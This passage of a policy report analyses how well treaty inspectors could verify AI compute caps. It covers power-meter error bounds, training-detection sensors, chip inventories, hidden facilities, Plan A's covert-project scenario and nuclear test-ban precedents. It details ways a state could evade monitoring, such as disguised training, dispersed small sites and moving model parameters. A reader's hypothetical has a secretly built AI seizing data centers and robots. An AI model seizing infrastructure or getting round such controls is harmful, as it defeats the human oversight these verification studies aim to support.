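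For a meter with a checked number format, *β* peaks at 1.16, when declared work takes up 42 percent of capacity. At that point, the hidden operations the meter cannot rule out exceed the total the machine could perform running only in the declared format.

This worst case assumes that every uncertain quantity takes its extreme value at once, which real hardware may not allow. Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of jobs that drew the same total energy. In one pair, the second job performed additional operations equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

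More information lowers the upper bound. If inspectors re-run the declared work on their own chips, they can measure how much energy it uses instead of allowing for the whole range, which reduces *β* to 0.34. If they also assume that any hidden work resembles parts of a language model that Kimpson and colleagues measured, *β* falls to 0.071, because useful work of that kind uses about five times as much energy per operation as the least energy-intensive case. Ruling out the low overhead of a chip that has not yet started work lowers *β* further, to 0.059.

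For use in a treaty, these figures must be expressed as an excess over declared work. The table gives the converted figures, first at the utilization where each bound peaks and then at 40 percent utilization, the level in the example of a declared run. The conversions are this report's own calculations from the published measurements.

| Conditions, each added to those above | Largest *β* | Utilization at that point | Excess over declared work | Excess at 40% utilization |
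|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter with checked number format | 1.16 | 42% | 280% | 280% |
| Declared work re-run | 0.34 | 83% | 41% | 75% |
| Hidden work resembles measured workloads | 0.071 | 96% | 7% | 15% |
| Overhead of a working chip only | 0.059 | 97% | 6% | 12% |

With only a meter and a checked format, a site could have done 3.8 times its declared work. That exceeds even a factor-of-two tolerance, which allows an excess of 100 percent. The demonstrated case also exceeds it, with hidden work at 0.41 of capacity and declared work at 0.216, an excess of 190 percent.

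Re-running the declared work brings the excess to 41 percent, which is within a factor of two but not within 30 percent. That would leave room for a standard error of just under 11 percent from noise. Only the last two rows come near a 10 percent tolerance, and neither meets it at 40 percent utilization. The excess grows as utilization falls because the uncertain overhead stays the same while the declared work shrinks. Most of the 0.059 comes from overhead. A trusted reading of the overhead would cut *β* to 0.030 and bring the excess at 40 percent utilization to about 5 percent.

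For a cap on a single training run, the site's total capacity matters more than these percentages. A site with 1,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. If the A100 results carried over, the demonstrated 0.41 would come to slightly more than 10^24 FLOP, enough for a training run of the size the MIRI draft bans. The best case, 0.059, would leave 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP unaccounted for, or 15 percent of the training limit. At a site with about 6,600 H100s, even the best case would leave 10^24 FLOP a month unaccounted for, although the error as a share of the declared work would be no larger. A meter accurate enough for a small data center may therefore be useless for enforcing the same per-run cap at a large one.

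### Conditions inspectors cannot yet meet

The better results depend on knowing the chip's clock speed. Voltage follows the clock, so inspectors need to re-run the declared work at the speed the operator used. Kimpson and colleagues list three ways to find that speed: a trustworthy clock reading from the chip, a rule that locks the clock, or an external sensor that picks up the chip's electromagnetic emissions. None can be deployed today. Without one, re-running the declared work reduces *β* only to about 1, an excess of roughly 200 percent.

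Re-running also requires hardware that behaves like the operator's. Results from three other A100s of the same model were within 2 or 3 percent of the first one's. The *β* of 0.34 allows for a slightly larger gap, 0.05 picojoules per operation, but Kimpson and colleagues did not measure how much results differ between chip generations or cooling systems. If the gap were 0.2 picojoules per operation, *β* would rise to 0.54 and the excess to about 74 percent.

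The assumption about hidden work is different because no instrument can confirm it. Kimpson and colleagues base it on two configurations of one layer of the language model Pythia. A violator would presumably want to do useful work, which rules out the operations that used the least energy in their tests, since those only multiplied zeros. But the two configurations do not establish the minimum energy for every useful computation. A weaker assumption, that hidden training would use 16-bit numbers, gives 0.66 with the meter and format alone and 0.23 with re-running. At the worst utilization, those values correspond to excesses of about 190 and 30 percent.

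Even the 1.16 figure depends on confirming that the declared work ran and that it ran in the declared format. A power meter cannot confirm either.

Kimpson and colleagues took all their measurements on one type of chip in one computing cluster, and they read the energy from a counter inside the chip. An external meter would widen the uncertainty, because it would have its own calibration error and would also pick up cooling and power conversion. Control over the voltage, which they could not test, would widen it further. However, the upper bound may be too pessimistic if the extreme values cannot all occur together. The study offers no bound for a whole data center, where work can be spread across chips in many ways. The figures of 6 and 12 percent are therefore closer to a laboratory target than to an accuracy that inspectors could promise in a treaty.

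### Recognizing training

Sensors are much better at identifying what kind of work a chip is doing. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and used a program trained to recognize permitted work and flag anything else. The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had tried to disguise. When it ran continuously, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

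At the same false-alarm rate, a site with 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to require more evidence before raising an alarm or combine the signals from many chips. Kimpson tested a small model (168 million parameters), and the results depended on complete and honest recordings of permitted work.

Kimpson also cites two earlier studies from 2026. Gargiulo and Kulp used a current probe to separate training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 percent with readings from the chip itself. In the hardest disguised cases, detection fell to 48 percent with the probe and 43 percent with the chip readings, though a second test raised the probe's rate to at least 98 percent.

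A meter for a whole facility would be easier to install than a probe for each chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rise and fall in power, about once a second, as thousands of chips compute and then exchange results. Their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Against the most effective disguise they tried, it detected at least 87 percent of runs over a day, with false alarms in 0.1 percent of runs. However, all the power data came from a simulation, and other work with a similar rhythm can also trigger the method.

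The 97 percent accuracy is for recognizing training, not for counting the compute it uses. These sensors can detect training at a site declared as idle, which removes one source of error, but they do not show whether a declared run took 10^24 FLOP or 1.3 × 10^24. In the error budget for a compute cap, they reduce the allowance for mislabeled hours but not the allowance for utilization.

### Re-running declared work

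Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it, but they cannot expect a repeat of the whole run to produce the same model. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two runs from different random starting points produce different but equally valid models. Inspectors can reproduce a few steps, apart from small rounding differences, if the developer has committed in advance to the starting state and the order of the training data.

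The rounding differences arise because computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example where the same operation produces 0 on Nvidia's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100. *DiFR* (2025), which covers checking a model's answers, reports that exact matches are possible when the model, software and device are all fixed. Real services often vary all three, so an inspector has to decide how large a difference to accept. Baker and colleagues think the variation looks small compared with the signs of cheating in some training experiments.

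The accuracy of the check then depends mainly on how many segments inspectors re-run. If a tenth of a declared run never took place, and every false segment fails when re-run, inspectors would need to test 29 randomly chosen segments to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one. They would need nine if 30 percent of the run were false, and 299 if 1 percent were. These numbers do not depend on the length of the run, so a tolerance of 10 percent is fairly easy to meet. The assumption that false segments always fail is less certain, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for falsified data and code among the unsolved problems.

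Re-running segments shows how many operations the declared work required, but not what else the chips did, so inspectors still need a separate estimate of the total compute.

### Network traffic and on-chip counters

Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data, which inspectors could record and compare with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a timestamped hash (a short digital fingerprint) of all traffic entering and leaving a data center. The operator would later have to show that the declared work matched the fingerprints. The design is schematic and untested, so its error is unknown.

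Measuring the volume of traffic is simpler but gives inspectors less information. Scher and Thiergart rate monitoring communication within servers as moderately feasible, but warn that the traffic from training and from answering queries may look too similar. Baker and colleagues add that recording all traffic between individual chips would require new hardware next to the chips. Recorders placed further away would capture only part of it.

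Counters inside the chips could avoid much of the guesswork, and Baker and colleagues think on-chip methods could eventually give the smallest margins of error. But today's counters are hard to trust because they are read by software under the operator's control, as *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) points out. Kimpson and colleagues write that the tamper-resistant connections and verified monitoring software needed to rely on the counters do not yet exist.

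*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tries to avoid relying on trusted counters by giving a chip test calculations and measuring how quickly it responds. A busy chip responds differently from an idle one, but this gives statistical evidence of use, not a count of operations. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites a system that used 24 detailed counters to identify workloads with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, but with an overhead of 1,200 to 5,300 percent. If that overhead is extra running time, an hour's work would take at least 13 hours, so inspectors could use such counters only on short samples.

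## Compute outside the accounts: chip counts and scenario models

Power meters, current probes and re-run training segments all require access to the chips, so a state can evade these checks by keeping some of its chips in an undeclared building. The amount of compute left out of the accounts this way depends on how many chips the state can hide, which in turn depends on how well others can count the world's chips and find the missing ones.

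### What public inventories have found

Epoch AI has tried to count the chips from public sources, and Koopmanschap and Barten use the results to judge how well inspectors might do. Epoch estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Its researchers have used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify the facilities that house about 15 percent of them, or 3 million. They have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, though often without learning where the chips are.

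That leaves 4.5 million chips. Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and the other 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, which would leave around a million chips, or 5 percent of the total, unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

None of this shows how many chips anyone is hiding. An unknown owner may be a university or a small cloud company that nobody has asked. Epoch also searched only for large sites, whereas treaty inspectors could demand declarations and sales records and draw on intelligence agencies. But knowing who owns the chips doesn't rule out hidden chips, because a company can resell or move them.

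New chips are much easier to follow. Taiwan's TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need, three companies make their high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. Inspectors would then need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the treaty, because the hidden stock could no longer grow. The analysis covers only specialized AI chips and leaves open whether gaming processors could also support a violation.

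### How small a hidden facility can be

If the records are incomplete, inspectors have to look for the data centers themselves. They can recognize one from above by its cooling equipment, which is less conspicuous at smaller facilities.

| Facility, in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
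| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 2,000 square meters of floor space. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore suspicious. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive exterior.

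Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of a data-center classifier by Joshua Clymer. The classifier found every facility above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5 to 3.2 MW. They conclude that facilities remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. They acknowledge that this figure rests on a single open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

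Electricity records are of limited use for identifying data centers, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw nearly constant power day and night. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency-mining sites, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 MW, a figure they consider likely to be too low, and that between 10,000 and 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW. Inspectors could conceivably visit every data center above 10 MW, but could not quickly visit all those above 0.1 MW. They would also need local utilities to cooperate to get the electricity records, whereas satellites can photograph a country without its permission.

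Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place, but they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000. A state could divide its chips among several small buildings. Training across separate sites is less efficient, but methods that need little communication between chips are improving. Satellites can't reliably detect a site of 1,000 chips, so if a state used ten such sites, supply records would be the only way to bound the total.

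Some proposed treaties limit cluster speed at levels close to what inspectors could find. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, a proposal by Miotti and colleagues bans clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100-equivalents), and one by Anthony Aguirre sets the limit ten times higher. The MIRI draft is far more demanding, because it requires monitoring clusters above 16 H100s.

### From hidden chips to operations

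A hidden chip's contribution to a training run depends on how long and how efficiently it works. One H100-equivalent running at 35 percent of its rated speed performs about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. This rate is slightly below the 40 percent used in earlier examples, to allow for breakdowns. Ten thousand such chips perform about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, roughly 110 times the MIRI draft's limit on a training run.

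The table compares hidden stocks of different sizes with that limit and with errors at declared sites. The last two columns give the cap at which a year of hidden computing equals 10 or 30 percent of the permitted run.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Cap at which this equals 10% | Cap at which this equals 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11 months | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
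| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 33 days | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3.3 days | 1.1 × 10^27 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 8 hours | 1.1 × 10^28 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 500,000 | 5.5 × 10^27 | 1.6 hours | 5.5 × 10^28 | 1.8 × 10^28 |

The times assume 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers at half the rated speed, they would be about a third as long.

If inspectors can find every facility above 10,000 H100-equivalents but nothing smaller, one hidden facility just under that size matters more than a 10 percent error at declared sites when the cap is below about 10^27 FLOP. Above that cap, the error matters more. If 100,000 chips can be hidden, the cap at which the two are equal rises to about 10^28 FLOP. Both figures would double if the hidden chips ran for two years instead of one.

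The highest proposed caps are close to the first figure, and the others are far below it. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four ban training above a set limit. The limit is 10^24 FLOP in the MIRI draft, 10^25 in the proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10^27 in those by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre. At 10^27, a year's work by 10,000 hidden chips equals about 11 percent of the cap, which is comparable to the error in a good measurement at a declared site. Under the MIRI limit, the same chips could train a model in a year with almost seven doublings more compute than the cap allows. At the earlier estimate of 3 points per doubling on the Epoch Capabilities Index, that is a gain of about 20 points, compared with 0.4 for a 10 percent excess. The estimate may not hold over such a wide range, but only a very large error in it would change the comparison.

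To keep hidden chips from adding 10 percent to a run of 10^24 FLOP over a year, inspectors would have to find every group of more than nine H100s, and a single server typically holds eight.

These comparisons assume that a violator can add hidden compute to a permitted run. It could train a model up to the cap at a declared site, copy the model's parameters, and continue training elsewhere. If inspectors prevent the copying, the hidden site has to start from scratch and reach the cap by itself. Ten thousand chips could do that within a year only if the cap were below 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. A violator could weaken this protection by starting instead from a model whose parameters are already public.

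Lowering the cap also does not limit hidden chips. A guard band protects against errors at declared sites because those errors are a percentage of the permitted run and shrink with it. Ten thousand hidden chips perform 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP a year whether the cap is 10^24 or 10^27. If the dangerous level is 10^26, honest states can stay far below it while a cheat reaches it within a year. A lower cap also increases the cheat's advantage over its rivals, because it allows them less compute.

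### A hidden project in Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, takes the opposite approach in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development but keep building data centers. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, summarizes the agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Both countries would move their chips into data centers that the other could audit, and would jointly raise a ceiling on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and use these to study how to make more powerful systems safe.

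In *Introducing Plan A*, the forecasters estimate that the two countries could track 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centers that are hard to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the plan, estimates that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centers that states could declare.

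Public evidence does not yet show that 98.5 percent of chips can be tracked. At that share, about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips Epoch counts would be untracked. Epoch cannot link 15 times that many to a major owner, and it knows the locations of far fewer chips than it can link to owners. The forecasters assume much more cooperation from governments and chip companies than Epoch had, so the target may still be achievable.

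A small error in the tracked share also has a large effect on the hidden stock. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029. If inspectors track 98.5 percent of them, 3 million are hidden. Tracking 97.5 percent instead raises the hidden stock by two thirds, to 5 million.

The covert Chinese project in one branch of the scenario is much smaller, at about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the world total. A supplement to the scenario estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that a competent Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for later detection. The untracked 1.5 percent is therefore close to the pessimistic end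 of the range, while the project in the story is about a third of the median.

### Why the forecasters expect it to take a decade

*Introducing Plan A* reports that the hidden project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. This surprised one reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement, who asked why the project would take so much longer than the scenario's uncontrolled race. In that race, superintelligence arrives in 2031, about a year after the pause would take effect, but the hidden project seems to need until about 2044.

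One of the authors replied that compute is a main driver of progress and the covert project has very little. In a normal race, about 100 million of the 200 million H100-equivalents would go to AI research and development, about 200 times the covert project's 500,000. The author added that the result also depends on how many new algorithms leak to the project.

Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute. On that assumption, research with one two-hundredth of the compute would be about 14 times slower, so a year of progress would take about 14 years. This rough check agrees with the 2044 date, but it is a simplification and not the forecasters' own model. It leaves out leaked algorithms and any help that AI systems give to further research.

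The agreement depends heavily on what the hidden project is compared with. The 100 million H100-equivalents used for research are a world total, and no single developer in the race would control all of them. If the leading developer had a fifth of them and learned nothing from its competitors, a hidden project would catch up much sooner.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time for one year's progress, against all 100 million | Time for one year's progress, against 20 million |
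|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 14 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.5 million | 8.2 years | 3.7 years |
| 3 million | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |

The square-root assumption is uncertain. If research speed rose in proportion to compute, the 500,000 chips would need 200 years to make a year's progress, but if it rose with the cube root, they would need less than six years. "More than a decade" is therefore a reasonable claim for a small hidden project with poor returns to research, but it is much less secure if the hidden stock is near the supplement's median. The forecasters disagreed about this part of the plan while writing it and remain unsure.

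The AI Futures Project's plan does not depend entirely on the delay. The group also expects that intelligence agencies would probably detect a project of this size, though it is less certain of that. By 2040 it expects new tools, including reliable lie detectors, to show that no hidden project exists, but those tools are part of the scenario and do not exist today.

### What could shorten the decade

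Plan A requires companies to publish their algorithms, so that neither country has to guess what the other has discovered. A hidden project would get the same discoveries without doing the research. The AI Futures Project therefore wants permitted progress to come mainly from more compute, which a hidden project cannot copy, and wants governments to slow research on algorithms.

The decade depends on that slowdown. In the scenario, the hidden project has one four-hundredth of the world's chips in 2029. If published algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the project's effective compute would equal that of the entire 2029 stock after 5.5 years. This would take 2.6 years if efficiency improved tenfold a year, and nearly 15 years if it improved 1.5-fold. A single training run uses only part of the world's compute, so the project could match the largest run of 2029 sooner.

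Readers of the announcement doubted that governments could achieve the slowdown. One argued that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to make a dangerous system on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict publication. Another pointed out that new techniques might improve models whose parameters are already public. A third imagined a company publishing an incomplete description of a small improvement, which competitors copy before any regulator understands it. This reader expected bureaucracy to slow algorithmic progress by no more than a factor of two, and thought governments would be much better at controlling physical objects such as chips and factories.

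Another reader replied that restricting publication would not keep very efficient algorithms from the American and Chinese governments if their officials oversaw each other's laboratories. Each government could then use such an algorithm in secret, on far fewer chips than a hidden project would need today.

Friedman raises the political objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, pointing out that the forecasters individually give Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. They also estimate a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. A hidden project that needs 14 years to match one year of the uncontrolled race would make only eight or nine months of such progress in ten years, so it is a small threat to a treaty that may not last that long.

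### When declared compute is scarce

The same number of hidden chips can matter much more under one treaty than under another. A reader asked why the two governments should not dismantle the factories and destroy many of the chips. One author replied that this might be as good as Plan A, but warned that a covert project with 100,000 chips, which would gain little advantage under Plan A, might gain a lot in a world without other AI development. By 2040, the project might have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient and be only a few years from automating AI research.

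The arithmetic supports the warning. If each of those chips is one H100-equivalent, 100,000 of them add 0.05 percent to a declared stock of 200 million, 10 percent to a stock of 1 million, and 100 percent to a stock of 100,000. Under a treaty with a 10 percent tolerance for excess total compute, 100,000 hidden chips are tolerable only if the declared stock is at least 1 million. If the parties cut declared compute by 90 percent, they also have to find 90 percent of the hidden chips to keep the excess at the same percentage.

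The covert project's share of total compute understates the risk it poses, because states in Plan A have agreed not to exceed a capability ceiling, however many chips they own, and the project ignores it. Once the project passes the ceiling, its system may be more capable than any the honest states are allowed to run on their declared chips. Those chips still help the honest states, which could quickly resume development with hundreds of times more compute than the project if they discovered the violation.

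The reader who proposed dismantling the industry thought that large stocks could also help a cheater. A secretly built AI, more capable than any other, might seize a few percent of the declared data centers, along with the robots and drones of an advanced economy. In a world with few computers and robots, it would first have to build them, and other countries would probably notice. The reader also put the chance that espionage would discover such a project above 70 percent. The author's side has models of both AI progress and secret sites, but did not consider the answer obvious.

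Hidden chips eventually wear out, which favors dismantling. The reader understood that most fail after about five years of use. If that is the average life and the project could not replace its chips, 10,000 hidden chips would perform about 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP before they failed, which is still 550 times the MIRI limit. Wear therefore prevents a hidden project from growing or lasting indefinitely, but does not make it harmless. A violator might also leave its chips switched off until it had an algorithm worth running.

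### MIRI's answer to the charge of cheating

The MIRI draft combines a low cap with a ban on further development, so hidden chips are an especially serious problem for it. In a post answering the objection that countries would cheat, MIRI accepts that some chips will escape. The post gives a guess of between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, from chips hidden before the agreement or gaming processors adapted for AI. It expresses hope that this is few enough not to be a major concern, but calls the outcome hard to predict.

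By the conversion above, those chips could perform between 1.1 × 10^26 and 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP a year, or about 110 to 5,500 times the draft's limit on a training run. Even the low end of the guess far exceeds any tolerance discussed so far. The limit can bind declared data centers, but chip counts alone cannot show that nobody is exceeding it.

MIRI therefore also relies on other controls. The agreement would restrict research that makes AI more capable or more efficient, and auditors might work inside companies that used to do it. Leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. The author guesses, with uncertainty, that if the top 500 stopped working on the most advanced systems, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate. Monitoring 500 known people would be much easier than searching every air-conditioned building for chips. Restricting human researchers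 would achieve less if AI systems could do the research themselves, which is one reason MIRI wants an agreement soon.

Chip controls alone would not stop the research. According to early work that MIRI cites, researchers developed about two thirds of recent innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s, and about two thirds with less than 10^22 FLOP of experiments. The draft uses the same two amounts as thresholds below which work goes largely unmonitored. However, researchers often need larger runs to show that a new method works. MIRI suggests a list of approved techniques for any run above 10^22 FLOP, so that a covert project could not test new methods at scale on monitored chips, though it could still test them on hidden ones.

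The last part of the answer is deterrence. MIRI expects that leaders who see superintelligence as a threat to human survival would respond to a violation with sanctions and, if necessary, destroy the violator's AI infrastructure. Inspectors then don't have to be certain of finding every hidden chip, as long as a government considering a violation expects the risk of discovery to outweigh the gain.

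The risk of discovery grows with time. Suppose intelligence agencies have a 20 percent chance each year of discovering a hidden project. The chance that they discover it before it succeeds is 96 percent if it needs 14 years, 49 percent if it needs three years, and 2 percent if it needs only 33 days, which is how long 1,000 hidden chips would take to exceed the MIRI limit. Deterrence therefore works better against a long effort to build superintelligence than against a single training run slightly above a low cap.

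A commenter on the MIRI post doubted that threats would restrain everyone. A drug cartel, for example, might buy surplus chips and hire unemployed researchers. The reply was that existing chips would still have a legal market for running today's models, that governments would suppress smuggling, and that few people have the necessary skills. Even so, the coalition would need to know what a cartel or a state could achieve with the chips missing from its accounts.

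A MIRI post considers an experiment in which international authorities could run a closely supervised project with only as many chips as they think a violator has, and observe how far it gets. The result would replace some of the guesswork about how many hidden chips a treaty can tolerate. But the project would also mean developing the kind of system that the treaty is supposed to prevent, and the post takes no firm position on whether the knowledge would be worth that risk.

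## Arms control cases: how earlier treaties set their tolerances

Governments that limited nuclear weapons could not measure a rival's compliance exactly, so they had to decide how large an undetected violation they could tolerate. The parties to a compute treaty would face the same difficulty. A limit on the size of a nuclear test resembles a cap on a single training run, and accounting for a country's plutonium resembles enforcing a cap on its total compute.

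### The 150-kiloton limit

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons with yields above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and the Hiroshima bomb's was about 13 kilotons. The Americans estimated Soviet yields from a distance, using the seismic waves that underground explosions send through the Earth.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, reported that these yield estimates were usually considered accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that in 95 cases out of 100 the true yield would lie between half and twice the best estimate. Most seismologists thought newer methods would reduce the factor to about 1.5. If the two countries also calibrated the Soviet test site with explosions of known yield, it could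 fall to 1.3, the accuracy already possible in Nevada.

The last two columns of the table convert these factors using the rule that inspectors can reliably detect only an excess of at least 3.29 standard errors.

| Uncertainty factor | 95 percent range for a test measured at 150 kilotons | Standard error | Smallest yield a single reading reliably exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75–300 | 35% | 480 kilotons |
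| 1.5 | 100–225 | 21% | 296 kilotons |
| 1.3 | 115–195 | 13% | 233 kilotons |

By this measure, the treaty began with a tolerance of more than three times its limit. Even the best method in the table would reliably detect only excesses of 55 percent or more. The European Commission's 30 percent margin for compute estimates gives the same figure.

In 1987, a Defense Department official told the Senate that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300, twice the legal limit. The Office of Technology Assessment called such statements misleading. It calculated that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below. The chance that two such tests would both measure that low was about 1 in 1,600, and for three tests it was about 1 in 64,000.

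Those odds are too reassuring, because a violator can escape with any reading that an honest test could have produced, not just one of 150 or below, as acknowledged in the study. To accuse no more than 5 percent of honest tests at the limit, the Americans would have to set their threshold for an accusation at about 268 kilotons. A single 300-kiloton test would then escape 38 percent of the time, two would both escape 14 percent of the time, and three would all escape 5 percent of the time.

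If measurement errors are random, a government that needs a series of tests still becomes more likely to be caught with each one. Repetition protects a compute treaty much less, because a violator may need only one successful training run. Once it has the model, it can copy the parameters as often as it likes without giving inspectors anything new to measure.

### Accusations of cheating

By 1987 the Reagan administration had concluded that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment disagreed. Depending on the method, the best estimates for about 10 of the more than 200 Soviet explosions since 1974 could be above the treaty's limit of 150 kilotons. But the same methods put about as many American tests above the limit, and all the estimates were within the range expected from explosions of 150 kilotons or less.

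Even an honest state would have aroused suspicion. If it conducted 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons and the monitors' uncertainty was a factor of two, there was a 92 percent chance that at least one would register at 225 kilotons or more. Inspectors who check hundreds of training runs near a cap would also get some alarming readings, so they should consider all the readings before accusing anyone based on the highest one.

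A bias made Soviet tests look larger still. Seismologists had derived the relation between seismic signals and yield largely from tests in Nevada, where hot and possibly partly molten rock absorbs much of the seismic energy. The cold, solid rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it much better, so an explosion of the same size produces a stronger signal there. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed overestimated yields and incorrect claims of Soviet cheating to the failure to allow for this difference.

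The Americans preferred to measure on site. In a method called CORRTEX, technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole beside the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable, and the wave's speed reveals the yield. Officials claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. The two countries tried on-site measurement together in 1988. Sykes and Ekstrom's *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* reports a seismic estimate of 113 kilotons for a Soviet explosion that September, very close to the on-site results. A protocol added on-site methods to the treaty in 1990.

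Sykes and Ekstrom's seismic estimate has an uncertainty factor of about 1.6 at the 95 percent confidence level used for the other figures. They report a factor of 1.28, which looks as good as CORRTEX's only because it is at 68 percent confidence.

Calibration would help compute inspectors as much as it helped seismologists. Inspectors can calibrate by re-running declared work on a trusted chip, which greatly reduced how much work could be hidden in the power-meter study. However, a data center's operator can change the chips' voltage or number format the day after calibration, whereas a test site's geology stays the same. The closest equivalent in nuclear testing was muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Experts thought this was feasible in salt for explosions below 10 kilotons, which are far too small to breach the 150-kiloton limit.

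### A standard that followed the instruments

In 1974, American officials considered a factor-of-two uncertainty the best that seismology could achieve and good enough to verify the treaty. They stated it at 90 percent confidence, which is looser than the later 95 percent. By 1988 the acceptable factor had fallen to 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that many people believed officials had chosen 1.3 only because CORRTEX could achieve it. The office argued that the standard should depend on how much protection a country needs against a violation.

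The physical effect of a larger bomb had not changed in those 14 years. By the standard cube-root rule for blast, doubling the yield extends the radius of a given level of damage by 26 percent and the area by 59 percent. A general can therefore calculate how much more damage a 300-kiloton warhead would do than a 150-kiloton one. It is harder to judge whether the difference matters, because that depends on what a government thinks nuclear weapons are for and whether it needs tests to develop new ones. The study compares the problem to a treaty that forbids two countries from crossing a frozen river. How thin the ice must be to stop them depends on how deep the water is and what they want on the other side.

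Even the first part of that calculation has no equivalent for compute. Scaling studies suggest that doubling compute adds about 3 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but no rule converts those points into military effect. Algorithms also improve, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP produces a better model each year, while the effect of a 150-kiloton explosion stays the same.

The study also advised against setting a limit where tests only slightly above it would be especially valuable. A guard band follows the same reasoning. Weapon designers had some idea where the valuable tests began, but nobody can yet identify that point for training runs.

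A low limit on nuclear tests made measurement error easier to tolerate in one respect. With a factor of two uncertainty, a test measured at 100 kilotons could be as large as 200, but one measured at 1 kiloton could be no larger than 2, and an extra kiloton may offer little reason to cheat. A low cap on compute doesn't have this advantage, because doubling a small training run improves the model at least as much as doubling a large one.

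Because designers could not predict a yield exactly, the two governments also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would lead to consultations and would not count as violations. AI developers have less excuse for a breach, since they can count operations during a run and stop before they reach the cap. But a run 5 percent over the cap adds only about 0.2 points on the index, so a similar clause would be safe if it limited the size of a "slight" breach.

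### Eight kilograms of plutonium

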